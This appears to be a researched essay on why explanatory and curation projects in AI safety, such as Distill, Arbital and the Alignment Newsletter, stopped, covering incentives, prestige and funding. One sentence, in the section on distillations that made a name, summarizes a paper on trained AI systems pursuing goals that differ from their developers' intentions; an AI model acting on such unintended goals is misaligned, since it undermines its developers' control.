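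They also decided that the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills an article required held authors back more than the lack of a venue did. The authors' work alone often took more than 100 hours per article.

The editors presented this as their own judgment, without surveying authors or hiring committees. Citations are a form of academic credit, but the 2018 figures do not necessarily contradict the editors, because they show only that other researchers used the articles. They do not show whether a university hired or promoted the authors because of the articles, or whether the same articles would have received fewer citations on the authors' own websites. A doctoral student who needed a peer-reviewed publication may also have benefited more than the editors noticed.

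Olah's own career gave him some reason to expect outside approval to help. In the podcast interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled that a fellowship for young people gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked, and that previously unsupportive adults then "totally came around". He thought the approval was worth more to him than the money. Distill could offer its authors only approval, and the institutions that mattered for their careers did not necessarily value it.

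If the editors were right, they had taken on many of their difficulties for little benefit. They had to reject submissions from people they had mentored and hold back their own articles so that Distill would look like a proper journal. For the same reason, they turned away articles that were substantially the same as work formally published elsewhere, so an author could not submit a clearer version of a conference paper. They came to think most authors would do better to publish on their own websites, using the free Distill template, and that several institutions could collaborate on a standalone site without any one of them appearing to own the result.

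### Full-time editors, or less work per article

One reply is that Distill's basic idea was sound but the journal had too few staff. One reader thought that reviving it would require at least two full-time editors with a shared vision. The reader also thought that a busy editor who delegates to junior people will burn out even sooner, because for the first six months or so, training them in the required skills and taste takes more time than doing the work alone.

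Two full-time editors would have had enough time. Fifty hours of help on each of the 13 papers listed for 2020 would come to 650 hours, about a third of one person's working year, which would leave plenty of time for rejected submissions, correspondence and training. But paying editors would not have resolved the conflict between mentoring authors and judging them, or persuaded conservative universities to count the articles. The journal would also have had to find two people with these rare skills who preferred editing to research.

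Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay published by the Topos Institute, looked for ways to reduce the work. Each Distill article needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and in her view the team had not made its methods easy enough for others to copy. She suggested that a successor build a library of reusable parts, so that someone writing about a new application of a standard algorithm could embed an existing interactive explanation of that algorithm instead of programming a new one. She also proposed that readers contribute, as they do on Wikipedia, and that universities and funders reward explanation through grants and new measures of impact.

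Reusable parts would probably save the most time on common methods. They would help less with the newest research, which has no existing diagrams to borrow. Templates also cannot replace the work of rethinking an idea to explain it well. Olah and Carter argued in 2017 that a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery.

Oderinwale had modest expectations of contributions from readers, noting that most arXiv papers have no comments on alphaXiv, a site where anyone can comment on them. Her proposal for institutional rewards faces the problem that defeated Distill, because a new journal cannot make universities change how they judge people. She suggested collecting better evidence, such as how much readers' understanding improves, to help persuade funders. Distill had a large readership but does not seem to have published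 such evidence.

### Whether a weak journal is worse than none

The editors could have continued with slower reviews and lower standards, and to some extent they already had. They had originally planned to give fast, responsive reviews and be deeply involved in improving each article. As they tired, the process became more like a typical journal's, and they were no longer sure it was worth the authors' time.

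Distill's editors also worried that the journal occupied "institutional space" and that someone who could run a similar project better might not start one while it existed. A new editor would have to compete with a famous name for a small pool of authors, and funders might think the need was already met. The editors added that people who admired Distill might copy a model that had not been sustainable even for a passionate team handling few articles.

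Almost four years after Distill paused, Oderinwale wrote that it had no successor. A replacement should have appeared by then if competition from Distill had been the main obstacle, which suggests that the shortage of time and skilled people mattered more. This is not conclusive, because the editors called the pause a hiatus and chose not to hand the journal over, so a potential founder might have waited to see whether it would return.

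The worry that an inactive project discourages replacements may apply better to projects that stop without saying so than to Distill, which announced that it had stopped taking submissions. Someone thinking of starting a weekly alignment digest, for example, could have seen an outdated listing of the Alignment Newsletter and concluded that one already existed.

In *An alignment journal coming soon*, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, managing editors of a planned journal for alignment research, warned that a badly run journal could waste researchers' time and that poor coordination with other initiatives could hinder the field. They plan to pay reviewers and credit them by name, and they want the work to be a justifiable use of time for someone's career. They said they would publish figures on reviewer load and turnaround times, and would continue only if community feedback was positive.

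## Why few people write explanations of other people's work

Distill's editors had hoped that peer review would win academic credit for explanations, but after four years they decided that it had not. Their hope responded to a common complaint that explaining other people's research is low-prestige work. According to this complaint, synthesis brings less career credit, less feedback from colleagues and a weaker claim to authorship than original research that takes the same skill and effort, so people who could do either choose research.

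Writers can get too little in return for explaining other people's work even if many readers are grateful for the explanations. Distill had more than a million readers and was still short of people able to write for it. If readers didn't want explanations, it would make sense to write something else, but if the problem is that writers get too little in return, a larger audience helps only if writers benefit from it.

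The claim that writing explanations brings little prestige is harder to separate from the simpler claim that good explanations take a lot of work. Either would explain why many people want to read explanations but few want to write them. The best evidence would come from cases where the credit for the same work changes, and a few experiments on Wikipedia come close. Arbital is a messier case, but its founder left an unusually detailed account of trying to find people to write explanations.

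### Arbital's search for writers

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the project to Alexei Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev turned him down, partly because so many similar projects had failed. By January 2015, Andreev was tired of looking for a startup idea and changed his mind. He reasoned that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code.

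They planned to tackle five problems, roughly in this order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings and karma, a measure of each user's standing. Each explanation page would cover one concept. Authors would mark which concepts a page taught and which it required, and the software would use these marks to assemble a sequence of pages for each reader. For instance, someone who wanted to learn Bayes' theorem but had forgotten what odds were could get an extra page on odds first.

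The founders mainly wanted to explain AI alignment, but they feared that a site about it, written mostly by Yudkowsky, would never become widely used or respected. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016, and the team turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics.

People told the team it was a great idea. The team held a writing party, set up a group chat, and approached forums and individual writers. At the site's height, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week. That was far too few pages, because a tailored sequence works only if someone has written every step of it. The team spent months adjusting the sequencing feature on a set of about 30 pages. Yudkowsky wrote a guide to Bayes' rule that readers loved, and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote one on logarithms, but guides that good took too long to write often.

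Andreev concluded in *Arbital postmortem* that everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations but "almost nobody would actually spend the time creating them". The evidence that everyone wanted to read them is weaker than it sounds, because it is mostly what people told him. Arbital had around 50 to 200 readers a day, or about 4 to 17 for each regular writer, and most were redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. A site with little on it can't attract many readers, though, and Andreev recognized that writers wanted readers, who in turn wanted good content.

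The team then switched from explanations to discussion. Users would write blog posts and create pages for individual claims, and others would vote on how likely each claim was to be true. This ran into the same difficulty. Andreev wrote in *What's up with Arbital?* (2017) that people who said they would love a debate platform were imagining that someone else would write all the content. He didn't blame them, because he wasn't willing to write it either.

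At the beginning of 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games, then came back convinced that the plan would not work. Rogstad and Zolayvar, who wanted to continue with it, left. Andreev began building a blogging platform alone, on the theory that people will keep doing what they already do. He emailed more than 100 mathematics bloggers and got quite a few enthusiastic replies. By that summer he often sat down to code and found he couldn't. He struggled for the rest of the year, then gave up and began to close the company.

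### Other reasons Arbital failed

Arbital had other problems besides a shortage of writers. For the first year and a half, Yudkowsky decided which features to build and how they should work. The rest of the team could not predict what he would want next, and he was often not in the office to tell them. He was also the only person using the product seriously, and he was not a typical user. Andreev used to joke that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. He thought the users most like Yudkowsky were people who write college textbooks.

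The product was also too complicated. A designer who helped simplify the screens kept urging Andreev to drop features, and Andreev later decided that the designer had been broadly right. The team built a question-and-answer system but could hardly test it because nobody was on the site to ask questions. Yudkowsky's description of the whole plan was 55 pages long, yet several readers of the postmortem had to ask what Arbital was.

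Nobody on the team had experience recruiting users or liked doing it. Some readers thought the alignment pages were superb, but one of them had found the site only by accident. By default, visitors could only propose comments, which the page's owner had to approve. The team had introduced this rule to keep out trolls, before the site had many users.

A commenter with startup experience pointed out that the postmortem never mentioned how the company would earn money. Andreev replied that the company had planned to make a lot, but that the steps from the product to profits were too indirect. Revenue would have let the company pay people to write explanations rather than just ask them to.

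These problems explain the company's failure better than they explain why so few people wrote for it. A simpler and better-advertised site would have reached more potential writers, but it might not have changed how many of them agreed to write and then wrote nothing. Andreev said the team had approached people who were excited about the platform and already blogged or debated a lot, and he expected a worse response from anyone else. He may have been wrong, because bloggers have their own sites and readers, which gives them less reason than most people to write for someone else's site.

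A commenter on the postmortem, apparently Yudkowsky, gives a different explanation. He writes that he had designed incentives for writers from the start and that the team ran out of time to build them. If so, planning to build ratings and karma last was a mistake, because Arbital needed its first writers before it had any way to reward them.

Yudkowsky wrote at length for the site without those rewards. Much of what he wrote explained his own ideas about alignment, so he had a motive that the people he wanted to write the mathematics pages lacked.

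### Answering a question and writing a page

Qiaochu Yuan, one of the people the team approached in 2016, promised to think about writing for Arbital but made only a few small edits. When later explaining why, Yuan said it was almost too easy to write about mathematics on Math StackExchange, a site where people answer questions that others post.

When Yuan answers a question on Math StackExchange, votes and thanks soon follow. The question supplies the topic, and Yuan can tell from its wording where the asker is confused. Writing an Arbital page seemed more like writing a Wikipedia article. Yuan would have had to choose the topic and guess what an unknown reader might not understand, and would never have learned whether the page had helped anyone.

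The modular design made this worse. If Yuan wrote a few pages of a longer sequence, those pages would make sense only if other people's did, and they would have to fit how those people had framed the subject. Writing the whole sequence alone would mean keeping all the earlier pages in mind while writing the next. Yuan thought the job would have felt quite different if someone had asked for an explanation of logarithms for Alice, then one for Bob, then one for Charlie.

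This only partly supports the low-prestige claim. Credit was one of the things Yuan missed, and Andreev had made the same comparison in 2017, writing that an answer brings "instant credit" while an explanation takes a long time and earns little. But an answer is also shorter and easier to write, and its writer knows who it is for. Even if Arbital had had prominent bylines and plenty of votes, Yuan would still have had to guess what the reader didn't understand.

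Yuan could not remember how much of this the team had heard in 2016, and blamed anything left unsaid partly on a mild feeling of pressure to be enthusiastic. Several commenters said Andreev could easily have tested the idea by asking people whether they would write. Given such pressure, many would probably have said yes. One commenter suggested a better test, which was to ask people to write something before the team built the software.

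### How Wikipedia gets its writers

People will write explanations without credit, as they do on Wikipedia. Its editors are unpaid, its articles carry no bylines, and most readers never learn who wrote them.

Benjamin Mako Hill, a researcher who studies online collaboration, compared Wikipedia with seven earlier attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia. *Almost Wikipedia* (Hill, 2013) relies mainly on 11 interviews, mostly with people who had started the projects. Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011) reported findings he had presented in a talk. Wikipedia's founders asked for encyclopedia articles, which were familiar to everyone, while some of the other founders were trying to invent a new kind of reference work. Wikipedia was also the only one of the eight projects that did not build its own software, which left its founders free to recruit writers and collect articles.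 One of the other founders recalled assuming that "content was the community's job," but said "there was no community."

Arbital had the same two weaknesses as the failed encyclopedias. Its founders spent years on software, and the software was for a kind of page that nobody had written before.

Hill's other findings are harder to reconcile with the low-prestige claim. He found that editing Wikipedia was quick and involved no commitment, and that weak authorship encouraged people to contribute. Perhaps people feel that work they sign has to be impressive, so they are more willing to make small, anonymous fixes, which can add up to an article.

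Combining small contributions from many people probably works better for facts than for explanations. Someone can add a date to a biography without reading the rest of it. But if ten people each add a paragraph to an introduction to Bayes' rule, someone has to make the examples consistent and remove the repetition, which is most of the work of writing an explanation. Wikipedia's record fits this. Its coverage of Pokémon was comprehensive, but when the foundation that supports the site had 187 staff, MIT Technology Review reported that most of the 1,000 articles volunteers had tagged as the core of a good encyclopedia did not earn even Wikipedia's middle grades for quality.

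Wikipedia also gives its editors more credit than outsiders can see. A founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter, identified in the replies only as Jan, wrote in a comment on Arbital's failure that it was "complete nonsense" to think a random crowd had written Wikipedia. He said that a dedicated community with its own hierarchy wrote most of it, and that good editors gained responsibility, official roles and real power over what the public reads. Much of his early work on the Czech edition was setting up rules and ways to settle disputes. He saw almost no such thinking in the Arbital story, though Andreev replied that someone had worked on it part-time.

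| | Math StackExchange answer | Arbital explanation | Wikipedia edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the topic | Someone's question | Writer's choice | Writer's choice, often prompted by an error |
| Intended reader | The person who asked | Unknown | Unknown |
| Smallest useful contribution | One answer | A page that fits a sequence | One corrected sentence |
| Reward | Quick votes and thanks, under the writer's name | Little | Little from readers, but standing among editors |

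Two experiments changed the credit that Wikipedia contributors received. In the first, *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (Restivo and van de Rijt, 2012), a random selection of the most productive 1% of contributors received "barnstars", small pictures that editors post on each other's pages as thanks. Editors who got one became 60% more productive than the control group. This is good evidence that appreciation from peers matters when the work stays the same, and barnstars cost almost nothing to give. But everyone in the experiment was already an exceptionally keen editor, so it cannot show whether thanks would get people who only read Wikipedia to start writing.

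The second experiment was about recruiting experts, which is closer to what Arbital needed. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2023), Chen, Farzan and colleagues invited academic specialists to comment on Wikipedia articles and varied what the invitations said. With the basic invitation, 45% said they were willing, compared with 51% when the message indicated that an article matched their expertise. None of the variations, including offers of recognition, had a significant effect on what the experts contributed. However, the experts wrote longer and better comments when the article was closer to their own field.

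The experiment gives some reason to doubt that small amounts of recognition are enough to recruit experts. Someone who holds the low-prestige claim could fairly reply that an acknowledgment on Wikipedia is worth very little to a professor, and that credit toward promotion might have worked. The experiment also shows why Andreev's early conversations were misleading, because a message can make people more willing in principle without making them do more.

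### Academic credit for synthesis

The review article is a respected form of synthesis in academia. It carries its authors' names and other researchers can cite it, so it earns a kind of credit that an Arbital page did not. A much-cited review may still do little for its author's career, because hiring and promotion committees usually want candidates who can produce new results. There seems to be little direct evidence on how committees weigh reviews against original papers, so this part of the claim that synthesis has low prestige rests mostly on what researchers believe about their own fields.

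There is some evidence on what credit researchers want for other neglected work. *Gaps between Open Science activities and actual recognition systems* asked researchers an open-ended question about how they would like to be rewarded for activities such as sharing data. Of those who responded, 54.5% wanted the work to count in research evaluations or career decisions, another 21.3% wanted funding, and 14.3% wanted awards or bonuses. Writing a review is different from sharing data, but people who want credit for either are asking their institution to value something besides new findings.

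In some circles, explaining a single work can even damage a writer's reputation. One writer rewrote a chapter of a handbook on the biology of aging in livelier language for a blog, with full credit to the original author. When the writer described the plan on a Reddit forum for academics, several people called it plagiarism and said that anyone considering it was unfit to be a graduate student. Some of them had thought the rewrite was meant for a journal, because the post originally talked about "publishing" it, but most did not change their minds when the writer corrected this. The writer told this story in reply to a commenter who doubted that academics would react so badly and thought that they generally like it when people try to understand their work. The Reddit responses are weak evidence of how hiring committees would react.

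### Calls and prizes for distillers

In April 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*, which proposed that some people make a job of explaining research. People on the alignment forums call this work "distillation", after Distill. Wentworth wrote that one of his own posts had come out about two months after he had roughly worked out the mathematics, because explaining it took so much effort, and that he still didn't think the explanation was very good. An independent distiller would choose research and explain it, as Robert Miles does in his YouTube videos, and an adjunct distiller would work with a particular researcher or team.

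Wentworth's example of an adjunct was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas from the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth believed Xu had done this as a step toward doing technical research himself. He thought that was a good strategy and expected many others to follow it. If they did, the field would get more explanations, but the people who had learned to write them would keep leaving for technical research.

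A student group at the University of California, Berkeley, soon announced a contest inspired by the post. The *AIMS Distillation Contest Interest Form* offered a first prize of $2,500 and many smaller ones. Entrants had to explain a piece of alignment research more clearly and add a new example or application. The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities, and the judges awarded 17 prizes. Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won first prize for explaining one of Wentworth's research programs.

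The contest got students writing, but the organizer judged it mostly by how many promising people it brought into AI safety. People had asked for the winners' details so that they could invite them to events. After talking to Wentworth, the organizer reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training program for alignment *researchers*. The contest rewarded explanation largely as evidence that a student might be capable of more prestigious work.

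Other schemes were similar. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* invited people to a six-week study group that autumn. *AISafety.info distillation hackathon* offered writing practice, prizes and consideration for future fellowships. *USD20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* came closer to paying for explanation for its own sake. It offered $2,000 each for up to ten pieces that drew on several sources, and it explicitly excluded original research. But a bounty pays for one article, and someone deciding whether to specialize in explaining research needs to know how they will support themselves the following year.

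A LessWrong member who had encouraged beginners to write distillations later judged that, of the many written after Wentworth's post, some were great but a lot were mediocre. The member had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. Wentworth had asked for distillers who would build up a rare skill, but contests and training programs mostly produced work by people who were still learning. The contests and programs may have lowered the status of the work they were meant to promote, because readers came to associate it with student exercises.

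Learning to explain other people's work well takes more than understanding it. One person who wrote an explanation of a post by Wentworth spent about three days on it, of which understanding the mathematics took two or three hours. The work also took about two hours of Wentworth's time, and the writer was still unhappy with the result.

### Explanations that made someone's name

Some syntheses have brought their authors a lot of prestige. "Risks from Learned Optimization," an influential 2019 paper by Hubinger and several colleagues, describes the risk that a trained AI system might pursue goals, and that those goals might differ from the ones its developers intended. One LessWrong commenter considers the paper a distillation, because it set out ideas that many alignment researchers were already using, and ranks it among the most valuable the field has produced, but few people describe it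 as a distillation. If people count the most successful explanations as original research, explanation will seem less impressive than it is.

The Alignment Newsletter is a clearer exception, because nobody could mistake it for original research. A year after starting it, Rohin Shah said it was what he was best known for, even though he had published research of his own by then. He had not expected this, and he may have been unusual, since most people who start a digest get far fewer subscribers.

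Recognition brought Shah little feedback. Apart from one colleague he talked to often, someone commented on the newsletter's content about once every three or four weeks, even though he also posted each issue on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where commenting is easy. He wondered whether readers only wanted the list of papers or already agreed with what he wrote. Researchers who post controversial new ideas on the same forums usually get replies that dispute them.

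Shah thought reputation alone would not have made the newsletter worth his time. He kept writing it because enough people in the field thanked him that he was fairly sure it was useful. He had no clear idea how it was useful, so he asked readers to fill in a three-minute survey.

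## Who pays for work that everyone can use free

Many readers thanked Shah for the Alignment Newsletter, but anyone could read it without paying, and one person reading it didn't prevent others from doing the same. Economists call something with these two properties, such as street lighting, a *public good*. People benefit from a public good whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to let others pay for it.

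Suppose a digest costs C to produce and is worth b to each of n readers. It is worth producing for the readers as a group if nb is greater than C, but a single reader will pay for all of it only if b is greater than C. When C is between b and nb, the digest is worth more than it costs, but no reader has a reason to pay for all of it.

### What an issue of the newsletter was worth

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) has enough figures for a rough comparison between the time an issue took to produce and the time it might have saved readers. The newsletter had 889 subscribers, and just over half of them, or about 450 people, opened a typical issue. Each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work, including the time of two other writers. Nobody measured how much time an issue saved its readers, but if it saved each of them ten minutes, the total would be 75 hours, about four or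 five times the work that went into it.

A reader who covered all the time the newsletter takes would give up at least 15 hours to save ten minutes. If all 450 readers contributed equally, each would give up only two or three minutes to save ten. But anyone who refused to contribute would still get the newsletter, as long as enough others contributed.

The ten minutes saved per reader is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If each reader saved two minutes, the total would be 15 hours, just enough to cover the lower estimate of the work but not the higher one. The result also depends on which readers are counted. Shah thought that even if most researchers in AI safety and policy subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. The table uses 150 for these researchers and assumes that all of them opened the issue. The last row uses the 2,443 subscribers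 and 39% open rate from the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*.

| Readers counted | Hours saved at 2 minutes each | Hours saved at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 150 safety and policy researchers, 2019 | 5 | 25 |
| 450 who opened an issue, 2019 | 15 | 75 |
| 950 who opened an issue, 2021 | 32 | 159 |

An issue takes as long to write for 950 people as for 450, so the newsletter's total value could double without any extra work. But the value to each reader stayed the same, so no reader had more reason to pay.

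Time saved is a crude measure of the newsletter's value. One subscriber wrote that without the newsletter they would not know how to find all the relevant new papers, and finding an important paper can be worth far more than saving ten minutes. But some people open an email and read none of it.

Shah did not know who most of his readers were, so he could not have billed them. He picked 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He could not easily find five of them, and six others were researchers with no publicly obvious interest in the risks he wrote about. He found it very hard to work out why people had subscribed unless he already knew them.

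### Four ways of paying

The simplest solution is to charge readers for subscriptions. A reader suggested this to Shah in 2019, pointing to Stratechery, a technology newsletter that the reader believed earned over $1 million a year from subscriptions at $10 a month. That would take more than 8,000 subscribers. If one in ten of the 889 subscribers to Shah's newsletter had paid the same price, it would have earned about $10,700 a year, or $10 to $14 for each hour of work. A paywall would also have shut out many of the newcomers Shah hoped to help, even though letting them read cost nothing. None of the ten lapsed projects is known to have charged its readers, so we can't tell from them whether subscribers would have renewed.

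A **single donor** can also pay for a whole project, if the work is cheap enough and the donor values it enough. AI Watch is a database of the people, organizations and tools in AI safety. Issa Rice began building it in October 2017, partly because he knew of no single place to find this information. Vipul Naik, who runs a similar site about charitable donations, paid him for individual tasks and also gave him a stipend. Of the time he worked for Naik, Rice could spend only one day a week on the site.

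Rice's task payments for AI Watch came to about $500 in total, with none after 2023. The stipend was much larger, but it covered all of his work for Naik, and Rice has not published his planned calculation of AI Watch's share. The arrangement had no fixed length, so it never came up for renewal, but Naik's payments to Rice for all projects fell from about $18,000 in 2018 to about $4,300 in 2019 and $400 in 2024. These totals don't show whether Naik had less to give or Rice had less time to work. A project like this depends on two people and could stop if it lost either one.

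Short grants have paid for larger projects. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and gave much of the money to individuals and small groups. It gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that had built or maintained about 15 projects for people entering AI safety, including a map of the field's organizations. The grant paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers for a year (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*). One of the people doing the work had been a full-time volunteer.

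The group later got more money. An entry in Longterm Wiki's online grants database, *1-year stipend to continue building and maintaining key digital infrastructure*, dates the LTFF grant to October 2023 and lists one other grant, of $91,000 for general support, in 2025. If the database is complete, the nonprofit may have gone some months between grants.

The LTFF also gave a one-year renewal grant of $121,575 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and helps run AISafety.info, a large collection of answers to common questions. The grant included a $71,000 stipend for Miles, which Zhang and colleagues considered well below what he could have earned elsewhere. They thought his other projects, including AISafety.info, were less successful than his videos.

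AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, has tried crowdfunding too. *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, posted on the funding site Manifund, asked for money to run more fellowships for writers and editors, and perhaps to hire developers and a chief executive. A later appeal on another donation site opened with "Stampy is about to die." The project usually spent about $12,000 a month and had cut this to $6,000 by keeping only a skeleton crew. It asked for $40,000, enough for three or four months. By February 2026 it had raised $375 from five supporters, enough for less than two days at the reduced rate.

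The theory of public goods roughly predicts this, since the site's readers can wait for someone else to save it. But few of them may have seen the appeal, and some who did may have thought the site was no longer worth saving.

### Why funders prefer launches to upkeep

Funders are fairly open about wanting to start new projects. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, the webpage of a fund that opened in August 2026, describes the fund's aim as becoming "a go-to funder for new projects". The fund also makes grants to existing organizations, but for new projects. Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, to distribute as they see fit. Its appeal to donors, *Regranting in 2026*, argues that a few successes can prove the program's value. One of its examples is $143,000 that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with another organization and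 received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety.

This reasoning is known as hits-based giving, and it can be sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100,000 would keep a digest going for a year and reliably produce $300,000 in benefits. The same money spent on a new research group might have a 5% chance of producing $10 million in benefits and otherwise achieve nothing. The group would produce $500,000 in benefits on average, so a funder who has enough money to fund many failures should choose it. A digest has little chance of becoming a hit on that scale, because the best outcome is usually that it keeps coming out.

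Upkeep has other disadvantages for a funder. It never ends, so the first grant may create an expectation of another every year, and its benefits are hard to trace. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, supported the grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development partly because he believed good infrastructure work often consists of "illegible and diffuse support". He was not especially enthusiastic about any one of its projects, but had heard of many people the group had helped.

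Applicants seem to have adapted to these preferences. Even when AISafety.info asked for money to survive, its appeal emphasized a better chatbot, new videos and other experiments, and listed writing more articles last.

The LTFF did pay for upkeep, despite the preference for launches. The stated purpose of its grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development was to "build and maintain" infrastructure. But two of the three managers who looked closely at the application doubted that it met the fund's standard, and some worried that the group was taking on too much. The application passed in a vote. The LTFF tended to approve a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. A project funded this way may have trouble renewing its grant if that manager has left.

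### How AI Safety Support ran out of money and energy

AI Safety Support had less success with the LTFF. Its curation services were a newsletter and a page called "lots of links", which one user called a favorite resource for seeing what existed in the field. It also offered career advice, health coaching and an online chat group for alignment researchers, and acted as a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages grants for projects without their own charity.

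The organization applied to the LTFF and ran out of money while waiting for a decision, which still hadn't come when its director, JJ Hepburn, announced the indefinite pause. When someone asked whether he had tried Manifund, he replied, "Funding wouldn't help at this point." He later confirmed that burnout and a lack of funds had both caused the pause. He said that even if someone had funded the whole project, he would not have wanted to be in charge the next time it needed money.

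A few days after the announcement, Hepburn learned that the LTFF had not decided on his application because it was short of money. The fund would already have rejected the application if the project had fallen below its usual standard. A few weeks before the announcement, he had been talking to a donor who could have paid for a full year but hesitated because the LTFF was undecided. The donor assumed that the fund had plenty of money and must know of some problem with the project. If Hepburn had known about the shortage, he could have told the donor, who might then have paid.

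One commenter believed the shutdown was entirely due to a lack of funding, but added that people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. This fits Hepburn's account. A timely grant might have kept the organization open, but after months of waiting, a grant would have come too late for him. The length of the grant mattered too, because one year of funding would soon have left him in the same position.

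Some of AI Safety Support's work continued after the pause. Hepburn said the chat group didn't need to close because it took little effort to moderate, though he wanted someone else to take it over. He had also started Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor, which continued one of AI Safety Support's services in another form. Ashgro helped keep other projects of this kind funded by handling the LTFF's grants to Miles and Alignment Ecosystem Development, and it hosts AISafety.info.

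### Whether money was the limiting factor

If a shortage of money caused most lapses, most should have happened when money was scarce. Funding was growing in 2021. In *May 2021* (2021), the Long-Term Future Fund expected to give away $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. The fund became more selective only at the end of 2022, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the shortage peaked around September 2023. By the end of 2022, Distill had paused, Larks had published his last review and Shah had sent his last issue. Of the ten lapsed projects, AI Safety Support fits the shortage best.

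A project can lack money even when funding is plentiful if its maintainer never asks for any. AI Lab Watch launched without funding, and most of the smaller projects are not known to have applied for grants. But several projects stopped even though they had money. Arbital had raised $300,000 from investors. CHAI reported that everyone who helped with the Alignment Newsletter could be paid, but most of the newsletter's writers gradually stopped contributing.

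A salary would not necessarily have kept Shah going either. When a reader suggested in 2019 that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that the newsletter would roughly double in length and that people would not read most of it. He could tell within about five minutes whether a paper belonged in the newsletter, but reading and summarizing it took much longer. Funding could have paid for another editor but could not have given Shah more time.

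Miles's experience also suggests that money alone is not enough. At the time of the LTFF's report, he had recently released a long video, but he had gone about a year without any before that, even though the fund kept supporting him.

Money mattered more for organizations that had to pay staff every month. Two examples come from outside curation. Arkose, which held introductory calls about AI safety with 311 professionals, closed because it could not find funding. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and received little or no feedback. AI Safety Camp, which brings people together to work on research projects, warned in an appeal that its organizers' savings were running out and that a program is hard to restart once its organizers have moved on. AI Safety Support was more like these groups than like a volunteer's newsletter, which can survive for years without a grant.

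### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers had decided to step back. They thought donors had trusted them personally, so they closed the fund instead of handing it to other people. Some planned to keep making grants part-time through other funds. Longview Philanthropy was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. A maintainer who had relied on the LTFF for grant renewals therefore had to persuade new people that the work was useful.

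The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, has a new team. EA Funds, which runs it, describes the fund's money as "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". Grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, which would suit a digest or database. But because the fund emphasizes new projects, someone who wants to revive a stopped digest may have a better chance than a maintainer asking for a third year of funding.

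Manifund is also still making small grants. Its regrantors had given out $5.1 million in 331 grants by mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant, about $15,000, would cover just over five weeks of AISafety.info's usual spending. In June 2025 a regrantor gave $60,000 to the magazine Asterisk's fellowship for AI bloggers. Like the bounties for explanatory articles, a fellowship gives writers only temporary support.

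Many people in the field expect much more money soon, because employees of AI companies own shares that may become easy to sell. EA Funds is betting that "a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive" and wants there to be enough organizations to use it. In July 2026, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, predicted that newly rich laboratory employees will soon look for ways to influence policy and find few kinds of projects to support (quoted in Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*). He wants funders to tolerate unorthodox people and to fund projects that do not all depend on the same assumptions.

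More money could help with upkeep. New donors may read a digest every week and value it enough to fund it on their own, as Naik did with AI Watch. They could also afford longer commitments, such as salaries or endowments. But there is little sign yet that they will fund this kind of work. The same issue of Transformer reported that Anthropic employees had given over $3.1 million to Public First, a political group that supports AI safety, which is nearly 80 times what AISafety.info was asking for.

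Funders also have limited time. Julian Hazell, an AI safety grantmaker, estimated in a post listed on Reletter's *Secret Third Thing* page that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If 60 people direct $200 million, each is responsible for more than $3 million on average. Checking a $40,000 request may take almost as long as checking a $400,000 one. As budgets grow faster than the number of grantmakers, small requests for upkeep could become harder to get funded, even though funders could afford them more easily.

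### When laboratory employees pay for reviews of laboratories

New donors from AI companies would also bring a conflict of interest, like the one Shah and Clark faced when they covered their own employers. An Anthropic employee who paid for a scorecard grading Anthropic and its rivals on safety would probably own shares in the company and know some of the people under review. Even if the donor never asked for a better grade, the maintainer would know that the donor decides on next year's grant. Short grants make this pressure worse, because the maintainer needs the donor's approval every year.

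Refusing all such money would also have a drawback. People inside the companies are well placed to judge whether a scorecard is accurate, and some may want outsiders to put pressure on their employers. The donations to Public First could be a sign of this, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic also supports some AI safety laws, including a Massachusetts bill that would require outside reviews of AI models, so the donations do not show that its employees would pay for harsh criticism of the company.

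Ryan Kidd, a regrantor on Manifund and co-director of the training program MATS, faced a similar conflict when he wanted to fund a study of how much good various AI safety projects had done. He regularly funded such projects and noted that their success would probably affect whether he stayed a regrantor. He therefore paid only part of the study's cost, so that other donors could contribute, and asked the researcher to publish the key results in a database where anyone could look for discrepancies.

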